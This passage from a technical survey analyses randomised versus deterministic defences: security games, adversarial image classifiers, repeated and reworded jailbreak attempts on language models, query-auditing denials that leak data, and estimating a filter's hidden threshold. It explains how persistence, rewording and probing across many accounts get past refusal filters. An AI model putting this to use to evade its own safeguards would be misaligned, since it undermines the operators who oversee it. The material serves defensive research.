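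As filters improve, it becomes harder to find two with different gaps. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, trained pairs of spam filters on the Enron emails, each using a different half of the features. Switching between the two at random made the system harder for an attacker to imitate, but the advantage faded as the training data grew, because well-trained filters mostly agree. The small chat models that Chang and colleagues tested also had many weaknesses in common.

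Vorobeychik and Li found that, in their basic model of two filters, the defender should normally either pick each filter with probability one half or always use the more accurate one. The benefit of mixing grows in proportion to how often the filters disagree, and the loss from mixing grows in proportion to the difference in their accuracy. The defender should mix equally if the benefit is larger and use only the more accurate filter if the loss is larger, so intermediate probabilities are never strictly better. The best probability in the two-filter game is intermediate, at 5/12, because its requester aims at particular attack types instead of trying to copy the system.

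### Security games

Guards face the same problem when there are too few of them to protect every target. Game theorists model it as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds. The defender protects some of the targets, usually on a random schedule. The attacker learns how often each target is protected, but not which ones are protected that day, and then picks one to attack.

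Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender has covered it. The game need not be zero-sum, since a target the defender values highly may be worth little to the attacker. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that the police at Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard have used such models to schedule patrols and assign staff. The paper cites savings of more than $100 million for the US government.

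*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three assumptions about what the attacker sees: nothing of the defence, only its probabilities, or the actual arrangement of sensors. In the paper's simplest example, two routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. The attacker may use one route or both. An undetected attack is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, while a detected one is worth −1 to the attacker and 1 to the defender.

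No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the sensor is on route 1, the attacker uses only route 2, and the defender then wants to move the sensor there. If the attacker can see the sensor, the defender's payoff is −1. If a coin toss places the sensor and the attacker knows only the odds, each route has an expected payoff of 1 for the attacker, so the attacker uses both. The sensor then catches one attack and misses the other, and the defender's payoff is 0.

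Kim and colleagues propose three uses of security games in AI oversight. A developer could use them to decide which human feedback to recheck for sabotage before training on it, or how to divide a limited number of reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. A company that runs several models could use them to decide which model handles which task, assuming that attackers will look for tasks assigned to weaker models. The last use is closest to choosing among filters.

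The proposal comes without experiments, and it is harder to apply to language models than to airport patrols. An airport has a known list of terminals, while the tasks and attacks that a language model may face are open-ended. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and add that developers often don't know how well each model handles each task and would have to learn it during use.

However, a mix can still be useful when the estimates are moderately wrong. If filter B in the two-filter game catches only 0.1 of type 1 attacks instead of 0.3, an operator who runs A with probability 5/12 still catches 0.43 of them. With the correct figure, the operator would have run each filter half the time and caught 0.5 of each type. An attack type missing from the table is a much more serious problem.

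### The dispute over randomised image classifiers

Researchers have studied single attacks most closely in image recognition. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. For a randomised classifier $h$, the error rate under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \text{ close to } x} \Pr\big(h(x') \neq y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered image. The attacker knows the classifier and its probabilities, and chooses one alteration before the random draw.

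Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued for randomisation. They considered a classifier with two labels and an attacker who incurs a small penalty $\lambda$ for altering an image. Under these assumptions, no deterministic classifier and attack are best responses to each other. The best attack pushes images just over the classifier's boundary, and the best reply is to relabel the strip where they land, which creates a new boundary to attack. They also proved that, for any deterministic classifier, choosing randomly between it and the best reply to its attacker, with suitable probabilities, gives a lower penalised error rate than using that classifier alone.

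The penalty is important to this proof. The mix uses the second classifier with probability less than $\lambda$, so an attack that fools only that classifier succeeds too rarely to justify the penalty. A deterministic classifier can't deter attacks in this way, because an attack on it either always works or never does.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues removed the penalty and let the attacker randomise as well in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). They proved a version of the minimax theorem for this game, in which both sides may have infinitely many choices. A best randomised classifier may not exist, but randomised classifiers can come arbitrarily close to the value of the game.

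A example with points on a line shows the benefit of choosing between classifiers at random. Half of the data sits at 0 and has the label −1. A quarter sits at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with the label +1. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. One classifier gives the label +1 only to points left of −1/2, and the other only to points right of 1/2. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every point. If a coin toss chooses between them, the attacker can still move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. But the attacker can move a point at 0 only one way, which fools just one classifier. The error rate therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

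A deterministic classifier that labels every point −1 does better still. Wherever the attacker moves the points, it gets the outer ones wrong and the centre right, so its error rate is 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two labels and no penalty, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

For refusals, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that a randomised policy refuses request $x$. The operator can get the same behaviour by drawing a threshold $\alpha$ evenly between 0 and 1 and refusing whenever $r(x) > \alpha$.
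2. A requester with a forbidden request wants the wording with the lowest $r(x)$. That wording is the best choice against every threshold, so knowing $\alpha$ would not help.
3. The randomised policy's error rate is therefore the average of the error rates of the fixed thresholds, each facing a requester who knows it. At least one threshold does no worse than this average.

The argument also covers false refusals, whether or not anyone tampers with permitted requests. But it compares policies by the total of both kinds of error, which can favour an impractical one. If −1 means "refuse" in the example with points on a line, the classifier that does best on this measure refuses everything.

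The theorem is consistent with the ten-filter example, where a die roll beats any single filter, because a threshold policy needs to know $r(x)$, which means running all ten filters. Each attack triggers nine of them, so an operator who runs all ten and refuses when at least nine flag a request catches every attack. Permitted requests trigger an average of 0.2 filters each, so this policy refuses at most $0.2/9$ of them, or about 2.2%, whereas refusing on any single flag could refuse up to 20%. The die roll is better only if the operator cannot run all the filters.

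Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a more general condition. Mixing has no advantage if, for any two filters in the available set, the set also contains one that refuses a request when either filter flags it and one that refuses only when both do.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses a way to make a randomised classifier deterministic by drawing its random numbers in advance, running one copy with each draw and taking a majority vote. This doesn't necessarily take many copies, because the number needed to keep roughly the same protection grows only with the logarithm of the number of alterations available to the attacker.

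The experimental case for randomisation has weakened since 2020. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, Pinot and colleagues reported that a mix of two classifiers labelled 55% of attacked images correctly, against 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) then showed that the usual tests overstated the strength of such mixes, and that under a better test they were more vulnerable than single classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude from this work that the training methods of Pinot and colleagues and of Meunier and colleagues are inadequate. The theorems still hold, but a mix helps only if its members fail on different attacks, and these training methods did not reliably produce such members.

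With more than two labels, randomisation can help even an operator with unlimited computing power. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, consider $K$ images with $K$ different labels. An attacker can make any two of them look identical, but not any three. A deterministic classifier must give each ambiguous image a single label, so it can protect only one of the $K$ originals. A randomised classifier can toss a coin between the two possible labels, which lowers the error rate from $1 - 1/K$ to $1/2$. This advantage approaches one half as $K$ grows.

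Such an advantage requires that the images can be confused with one another in particular patterns. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that one such pattern is a ring of five images in which only neighbours can look alike. The deterministic error rate is then 3/5, and the randomised error rate is 1/2.

A policy that can only answer or refuse cannot benefit in this way because it has just two labels. A system that can also pass requests to a person has three. Suppose each label is right for one kind of request, and a requester can make any two kinds look the same, but not all three at once. Randomising can then reduce the error rate from 2/3 to 1/2.

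## When the requester can try again

Few services close an account after one refusal, so a requester can usually send a forbidden request again, with or without changes. Under any-breach loss, a policy that does well against a single attempt may do badly against repeated ones. Repetition most weakens policies that make a new random draw for each attempt.

### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose each attempt gets through with probability $p$ and the operator makes a fresh draw for each one. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$. The draws are independent, so $N$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one breach is

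$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of a breach is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A requester needs roughly $0.69/p$ attempts for an even chance of success, so halving $p$ only doubles the number of attempts needed. To keep the chance of a breach below 1% over 100 attempts, $p$ has to be about 1 in 10,000.

In the ten-filter example, a fresh roll for each attempt gives it a one-in-ten chance of a breach, whatever its type. The chance of at least one breach is 41% over five attempts and 90% over 22. If the operator instead rolls once and keeps the result, the outcome depends on how the requester uses the attempts. The table gives the chance of at least one breach.

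| Attempts | Fresh roll for every request | One hidden roll, same attack type each time | One hidden roll, different attack type each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 100% |

Working through the types is more effective against the hidden roll than against fresh rolls, because each refusal rules out one type for good.

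Retrying also helps people with permitted requests. Suppose the ten filters wrongly refuse different requests. If the operator picks a filter at random for each attempt, someone who is wrongly refused gets through on the second try nine times in ten. If the operator always runs filter 4, anyone it wrongly refuses is refused on every try.

### When some requests are easier than others

The formula assumes that every request has the same $p$. In practice, a model may answer one forbidden request once in ten attempts and another once in ten thousand. The average success rate then rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

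A common way to describe such a spread is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 99$, the average chance per attempt is 1%, as before, but 63% of requests fall below that and about 5% have a chance above 3%. The density is $99(1-p)^{98}$, so the share of requests that withstand $N$ attempts is

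$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, 99(1-p)^{98}\, dp = \frac{99}{99+N}.$$

After 100 attempts, the average success rate is 50%, compared with 63% when all requests are equal. Bringing the share still unbroken below 1% takes 459 attempts with equal requests and more than 9,800 with this spread.

The easy requests tend to succeed first, so those that remain are harder on average. Among requests that have failed 100 times, the average chance of success per attempt has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. With any spread of probabilities, the average success rate after more than one attempt is lower than it would be if every request had the average chance.

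Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the general formula. For a Beta distribution with any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of requests still unbroken is

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha},$$

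where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The approximation holds for large $N$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the share falls slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. They fitted the distribution to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, because that method predicts that any request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

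They also found that an attack that works better on a single attempt may work less well over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, making small random changes to the text was at first less successful than using a specially trained model, but was more successful by the 15th attempt.

The simple formula holds for individual requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data from repeated jailbreak attempts on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as independence predicts. For most of the models, the average of that chance over all requests fell much more slowly, following a power law in which each doubling of the attempts cuts the average by the same factor. They proved that this happens only if enough requests have success chances near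 zero. On Llama 3 8B, the attack broke every request within the budget, so no especially resistant requests remained and the average fell faster than a power law.

A Beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds, because none has a chance of exactly zero. If some real requests can never succeed, the success curve levels off below 100%.

### The case against randomised defences

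In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should avoid randomness where they can because attackers can exploit it through repetition. They consider an attacker who needs only one misclassification and can submit the same input repeatedly at little cost or risk. The attacker sees only the final label and never has to improve the input. They call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in. The attacker may also be a group of people who all submit the same input.

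Let $c$ be the probability that a randomised classifier labels a given input correctly. If it draws new random numbers for each submission, it labels $N$ submissions of that input all correctly with probability $c^N$. If the designer instead draws the random numbers once and reuses them, the classifier gives the same label every time, and that label is correct with probability $c$, however often the attacker asks. Since $c^N$ is never larger than $c$, the fixed version does at least as well.

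This comparison averages over all the draws the designer might have made, so it may not hold for the draw in use. Suppose $c$ is 0.9 and the designer has fixed a draw that gets this input wrong. The fixed version then fails every time, while the randomised one has a 59% chance of handling five submissions correctly. An attacker who can choose among inputs will look for ones that the fixed version gets wrong.

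Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomised smoothing, a defence that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they had the underlying classifier label 100,000 noisy copies, sorted the labels into groups and took a vote within each group. They used the share of groups that voted correctly as $c$ for that image, and calculated the accuracy after repeated submissions from these values. For comparison, they built a version that uses the same noise every time. If the attacker knows this fixed noise, the mathematical guarantee that the vote normally supports no longer holds.

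The randomised version's accuracy fell as submissions accumulated, while the fixed version's stayed level. This happened with every number of copies per vote tested, including the original design's 100. Using more copies makes the vote more consistent, so repeated submissions reduce accuracy less. No attacker had altered the test images, so the result shows how often noise alone eventually causes an error.

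### A defence that did better with chance

Lucas and colleagues also claimed that fixing the random numbers reduces accuracy only slightly against an attacker who knows the classifier in full and alters the images. Two of their three tests support this. Fixed and random smoothing were about equally accurate under attack once each vote used around five noisy copies, and a defence based on a different kind of model gave nearly identical results with fixed and random numbers.

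In the third test, by contrast, randomness helped the defence. The defence adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The cleaning is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Under attack, the defence labelled 88% of images correctly with random noise, but only 67% when it used the same noise every time. With two alternating noise patterns it reached 83%, and with three it did as well as with random noise.

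Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, because the fixed version kept 76% of the random version's accuracy. But the fixed version got 33% of images wrong, compared with 12% for the random version, so the random version is clearly better against an attacker with a single attempt.

Whether the randomised version stays better under repetition depends on whether it classifies the same 88% of images correctly each time. If it does, accuracy stays at 88% however often the images are resubmitted. If instead every attacked image has an 88% chance of a correct label on each submission, accuracy falls to 68% after three submissions and 60% after four, which is below the fixed version. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of resubmission only for smoothing, so their data do not show which case applies here.

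The result for two patterns is odd because alternating in a fixed order involves no randomness. An attacker who exploited the order could aim each attempt at the pattern due next. Yet this simple rotation recovered 16 of the 21 lost points, which suggests that the attack program performed poorly against a target that kept changing.

A later paper, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. The researchers gave the attacker the random numbers that the defence would use. They tested one version that draws noise both before and during the cleaning, and another that draws it only before. Each version lost most of its accuracy only when the attacker knew all of its random numbers. They concluded that the defence's strength comes mainly from randomness and that the cleaning itself can be weak.

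In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested a defence of this kind on CIFAR-10. It labelled 71.9% of attacked images correctly when the attacker did not know the noise, and 23.7% when the noise was fixed and known. An attacker who didn't know the noise but averaged over many possible draws of the noise reduced accuracy to 59.3%. Changes designed for one draw worked poorly against another, leaving accuracy at 77.4%, compared with 86% for unaltered images.

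The fixed version in Liu and Wei's test did far worse than the 67% that Lucas and colleagues report. The two tests used different attacks and models, and may also have removed different amounts of randomness. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing the noise added at the start. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the version that also draws noise during the cleaning kept much of its accuracy when the attacker knew only the starting noise.

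On this evidence, randomness gives the diffusion defence real protection against someone who has one attempt and cannot see the random draw. This weakens Lucas and colleagues' claim that designers can remove randomness with little loss, but not their argument about resubmission.

### Resubmitting and rewording

That argument is about an attacker who sends the same input every time. A person with a forbidden request can also reword it, and rewording works against deterministic filters too.

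Suppose the requester picks a new wording at random for each attempt. A deterministic filter misses a share $m$ of the possible wordings. A randomised filter makes a fresh draw each time and misses a random wording with the same average probability $m$. With either filter, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-m)^N$. The requester's random choice of wording has the same effect as the filter's random draw, so the deterministic filter no longer has an advantage.

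A deterministic filter regains an advantage if the requester runs out of wordings. Suppose there are only five, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the filter. There is a 59% chance that the filter blocks all five, however often the requester repeats them. A randomised filter that makes a new draw on each attempt, and misses one time in ten, will eventually fail if the requester keeps trying. Real rewordings also resemble one another, so a filter that catches the first will often catch the next, and five wordings may be worth fewer than five independent attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts count as separate ones only if the wording or the target's behaviour varies between them.

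If the ten-filter operator uses a secret table to match each wording to a filter, sending the same message five times still gives only a 10% chance of a breach. Wording a type 4 attack in five different ways raises the chance to 41%, the same as if the operator picked a filter at random for each request.

### Repeated requests to language models

A language model that samples its answers draws a new one each time by default, so a requester can repeat a question word for word and may get a different answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating requests by sending 50 harmful ones to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at the default temperature of the program that ran it.

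With one answer per request, none of the researchers' three automated judges classed any answer as a success. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The judge that gave the 100% figure only checked for standard refusal phrases, so it counted incoherent answers as successes. The researchers looked through the answers themselves and put the share at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate based on subjective judgement.

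A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as a model's do. A judge that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless answers will flag about half of all requests after 100 answers each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. The 50% figure would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but the manual check largely matched the judge's verdicts on which requests had succeeded.

If all 50 requests were equally easy, a 42% success rate after 100 answers would mean each answer had about a 0.5% chance of success. A test that samples each request once would then find no successes about three times in four.

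The chance of full compliance was spread unevenly in Larsen's data. Of 3,504 pairings of a prompt with a model, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses, and the other 87% produced none. For the 454, the median expected wait for a compliant answer was two attempts. That median includes prompts that the model answered nearly every time, so it overstates what persistence achieves against a model that usually refuses.

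Requesters can make more progress by varying the text. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 attempts with small random changes got the target model to comply with 88% to 98% of the requests, depending on the judge and on whether the target was GPT-4.1-mini or Llama 3.1 8B. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Training can lower these rates a great deal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) builds on the finding that refusals in many models depend on one pattern of internal activity, which jailbreaks tend to suppress. Its method finds this pattern, blocks it and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the pattern the model now relies on and blocks that one as well, for up to ten rounds. The aim is for the model to keep refusing when an attack disables some of these patterns.

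They tested the result with up to 7,200 randomly varied attempts per request. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Model | 1,200 attempts | 2,400 | 3,600 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, original | 91.4 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama2-7B, retrained | 8.4 | 10.7 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, original | 73.9 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
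| Gemma2-2B, retrained | 7.5 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Part of the improvement comes from the models refusing more often. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the retrained Llama2-7B answered 46%, down from 72%, and Gemma2-2B answered 88%, down from 98%. Both models still complied with about 97% of ordinary requests.

### Why the curves level off

Against the retrained Llama2-7B, attacks succeeded on 8.4% of the requests after 1,200 attempts and 14% after 7,200. If every request had the same chance of success and all attempts were independent, the figure after 7,200 attempts would be 41%. After the first 1,200 attempts, the next 1,200 succeeded on 2.5% of the remaining requests, and the last 1,200 on only about 0.1%.

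So the attempts are not independent when all the requests are pooled, because a request that has failed many times is likely to fail again. Attempts on any one request may still be independent, since the attack draws new random changes each time, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that individual requests follow the simple formula under attacks of this kind. The likelier explanation for the pooled result is that requests differ in their chance of success. A minority have a real chance on each attempt and succeed early, while most have almost none.

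This levelling off is a serious obstacle for someone who wants one particular forbidden answer, since persistence stops helping after the first few thousand attempts. It is less useful to an operator who cannot tolerate a breach on any request, because refusal has already failed on one in seven.

The plateau also doesn't prove that the remaining requests are safe. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding per attempt, 7,200 attempts at each would succeed on only about 7% of them, and a large enough group of requesters could succeed on the rest. The plateau also applies to only one kind of variation. Coalson and Hong's training cut the average success rate of six other jailbreak methods on Llama3-8B from 10.9% to 0.5%, but an attacker who could write the first words of that model's reply still succeeded on more than 83% of requests.

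## What a refusal reveals

A requester who tries again can also learn from the failures, as in the ten-filter example when the operator keeps one hidden roll. How much a refusal reveals depends on the information the policy used to reach it. Computer scientists showed this for databases, where a refusal can reveal the number it should protect.

### Denials that expose the data

A statistics office may let researchers ask for totals and maximums over confidential records while keeping each record secret. Answers that are harmless individually can together expose a single value, as when someone asks for a department's total pay and then for the total without one employee. A query auditor is a program that checks each new question against the earlier ones and either gives the true answer or denies the request.

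Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, retells an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret real numbers, and the auditor must not let anyone learn any of them exactly. The requester asks for the sum and gets 15. The requester then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor denies the request. Deng (2010), in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, sets out what the requester can conclude:

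1. The largest number is not below 5, because three numbers below 5 add up to less than 15.
2. It is not above 5 either, because the auditor would then have answered. If the largest were 6, for example, the numbers could be 6, 6 and 3, or 6, 5 and 4, in any order, so the answer would not have fixed any of them.
3. The largest number is therefore 5, and so are the other two.

The auditor withheld the answer because it would have exposed all three numbers, and the denial exposed them just as completely.

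Deng shows that a denial can reveal a protected value even when the requester asks only for maximums. Suppose the requester knows that the largest of four numbers is 10 and asks for the largest of the first three. If that is also 10, the auditor can safely answer, since any of the three could be the 10. If it is lower, an answer would reveal that the fourth number is 10. The auditor denies the request only in this second case, so a denial also reveals that the fourth number is 10.

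Sometimes a refusal leads to a breach only after a later request is answered. In another of Nissim's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and a breach means locating one to within a single unit. The auditor denies a request for the sum of the first two numbers, which it would do only if both were very close to 0 or both very close to 100. The requester then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the auditor, ignoring its earlier denial, answers 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

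According to Kenthapadi, in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, earlier work overlooked the information that refusals can reveal, and an attacker could use some of the auditors proposed in that work to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

### Simulatable auditing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, a journal version of work they first presented in 2005, solve the problem by restricting what the auditor may take into account. Let $q_1, \dots, q_i$ be the earlier questions, $a_1, \dots, a_i$ the replies to them and $q_{i+1}$ the new question. An auditor is simulatable if its decision to answer or deny depends only on

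$$q_1, \dots, q_{i+1} \quad\text{and}\quad a_1, \dots, a_i,$$

and not on the secret data in any other way. The requester already has all of this and could run the same program at home to predict the decision. If $x$ is the secret data, then

$$\Pr(x \mid \text{history, denial}) = \Pr(x \mid \text{history}),$$

because the auditor would have issued the same denial for every $x$ that fits the history.

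A simple rule of this kind denies a question if a true answer would expose a value in at least one data set consistent with the earlier answers. The requester already knows that the sum is 15, so the three numbers might all be 5. In that case, giving the maximum would reveal all three. The auditor therefore always denies the request for the maximum, even when the numbers are 1, 4 and 10 and an answer would do no harm.

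*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* takes another approach, in which the auditor works out everything each denial reveals and takes it into account when judging later questions. This would have helped in the example with numbers between 0 and 100, where the auditor ignored its first denial. In the example with the sum of 15, a single denial exposes everything, so the auditor also has to work out what a denial would reveal before issuing it.

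We can apply the same test to a chatbot's refusals. A filter that reads only the request and the visible conversation is simulatable with respect to the model's knowledge, because its verdict doesn't depend on what the model knows. A filter that reads the model's draft reply may fail the test. Suppose it blocks a draft that confirms a correct step of a dangerous procedure but passes a draft that rejects an incorrect one. A requester could then propose several versions of the step and identify the correct one by seeing which is refused. To prevent this, the filter would have to refuse right and wrong guesses alike.

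### Why random denials don't repair the rule

An auditor cannot fully hide the reason for a denial by also denying some safe requests at random. Suppose it always denies the request for the maximum when all three numbers are 5, and otherwise denies it with probability $r$. By Bayes' rule, each denial multiplies the odds that all three are 5 by $1/r$.

Suppose the requester initially thinks there is a 1% chance of this, and $r$ is one half. One denial raises the chance to about 2%. If the auditor makes a fresh draw each time, seven denials in a row raise it to 56% and ten raise it to 91%, while a single answer rules it out. A higher $r$ only slows the increase. With $r$ at 0.9, it takes 44 denials in a row to reach an even chance.

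If the auditor reused the same random draw whenever a question was repeated, exact repeats would reveal nothing more, but the first denial would still double the odds when $r$ is one half. The leak disappears only at $r = 1$, when the auditor denies the request regardless of the numbers. This deterministic policy is the simulatable rule.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, prove a related limit for inspections. An inspector uses confidential reports of wrongdoing to decide where to look, and the organisation under inspection watches these choices to work out who made the reports. They require that no single report change the probability of any pattern of inspections by more than $\delta$. A natural way to meet this requirement is to follow the reports some of the time and choose at random otherwise. They prove that this method can never outperform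 inspecting entirely at random by more than $\delta$, however long the inspections continue. So the randomness protects whistleblowers only to the extent that the inspector gives up the benefit of their reports.

### Finding a noisy boundary

A filter's rule is harder to protect than the data in a database. The filter's verdicts have to depend on the rule, so a requester can learn about the rule from the verdicts.

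Suppose a filter refuses messages whose risk score is above a hidden threshold, and a requester has one version of a message that the filter accepts and another that it refuses. If the requester can make versions in between, each test of the middle one halves the remaining gap. Ten tests narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size.

Suppose the operator adds fresh random noise to each score, as likely to raise it as to lower it. The refusal rate then rises gradually from 0 to 100% as the underlying score increases, and passes 50% at the threshold. A single verdict near the threshold reveals little, so the requester has to send the same message many times to estimate its refusal rate.

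If the true rate is $p$, an estimate from $N$ verdicts has a typical error (its standard deviation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}.$$

The requester can tell apart two rates that differ by $g$ by checking which side of the midpoint the estimate falls on. With $N = 4/g^2$ requests, the typical error is at most $g/4$ and the midpoint is $g/2$ from either rate, so the requester picks the wrong rate about 2% of the time. Halving $g$ quadruples the number of requests needed. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 400 requests, and telling 50% from 51% takes about 40,000.

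Noise thus lengthens the search without preventing it. If every message the requester tries is refused either at most 40% or at least 60% of the time, halving the search range ten times takes at most about 4,000 requests instead of ten. That may be too many for one account with a daily limit, but not for someone with many accounts.

The figure of $4/g^2$ applies to rates near one half. Telling a rate of 0 from a rate of 1% takes only about 300 requests, because a single refusal rules out a rate of 0, and at a rate of 1% there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Two messages are impossible to tell apart only when the filter refuses both equally often, so that $g$ is zero.

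### Noise as a defence for image classifiers

Most experiments on this kind of search involve image classifiers that return a score for every label. The attacker makes small random changes to an image, checks how the scores change and keeps the changes that bring a wrong label closer to the top score. Byun, Go and Kim reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) that adding even slight noise to each image could neutralise most such attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

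Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that this overestimates small noise, because attackers can respond by making larger changes. Let $f(x)$ be the correct label's lead over its nearest rival on image $x$. The attacker wants to know whether a change of size $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ reduces this lead. The defender adds noise of size $\nu$ to each query, so the attacker sees

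$$f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fresh random draws. If $\nu$ is much smaller than $\mu$, the difference mainly reflects the attacker's change. If it is much larger, the difference is mostly noise.

For attacks that estimate the direction in which the lead falls fastest, Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows in proportion to

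$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt 2}{2}\right)^2.$$

When the noise is ten times the size of the attacker's changes, the bound is about 230 times what it would be without noise. But an upper bound only shows how many queries are enough for the attack, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the attacker needs more, and the experiments are better evidence on that question.

In those experiments, one attack almost never failed when the noise and the changes were both of size 0.01. Attackers can't keep increasing the size of their changes, though, because large changes give less accurate estimates of how the scores respond. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raising the size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

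The attacker can also send each image several times and average the scores. Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, so more repeats left fewer steps for the search. The table gives the failure rate of four of the attacks, as a percentage of images.

| Attack | No averaging | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30.1 | 16.2 | 12.1 |
| SimBA | 65.0 | 46.7 | 39.6 |
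| NES | 48.4 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| ECO | 72.0 | 76.1 | 79.3 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging the results of repeated queries has a limited effect. Each additional repeat helps less, and their bound contains an error term that repetition doesn't remove. Averaging removes the randomness but leaves the attacker with a blurred version of the scores. Still, an operator has to worry about the most effective attack available. Square, which changes randomly placed square patches, was already the most successful of the four attacks, and averaging cut its failure rate by more than half without extra queries.

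The noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, from 96.6% to 93.6% for one large network on CIFAR-10. Square, tuned to the defence, still failed on only 11.6% of images against that network. Noise helped more with a network that its developers had already trained on attacked images. Stronger noise raised Square's failure rate there from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89.5% to 87.4%.

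*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reassessed the defence with only 1,000 queries per image and noise of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, Square succeeded on 80.5% of images with the noise and 99.4% without it. When the attack was limited in the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the noise cut Square's success rate from 87.8% to 24.9%. The noise did not help against an attack that alters only a few pixels, which succeeded on 82.9% of images with the noise and 79.8% without it.

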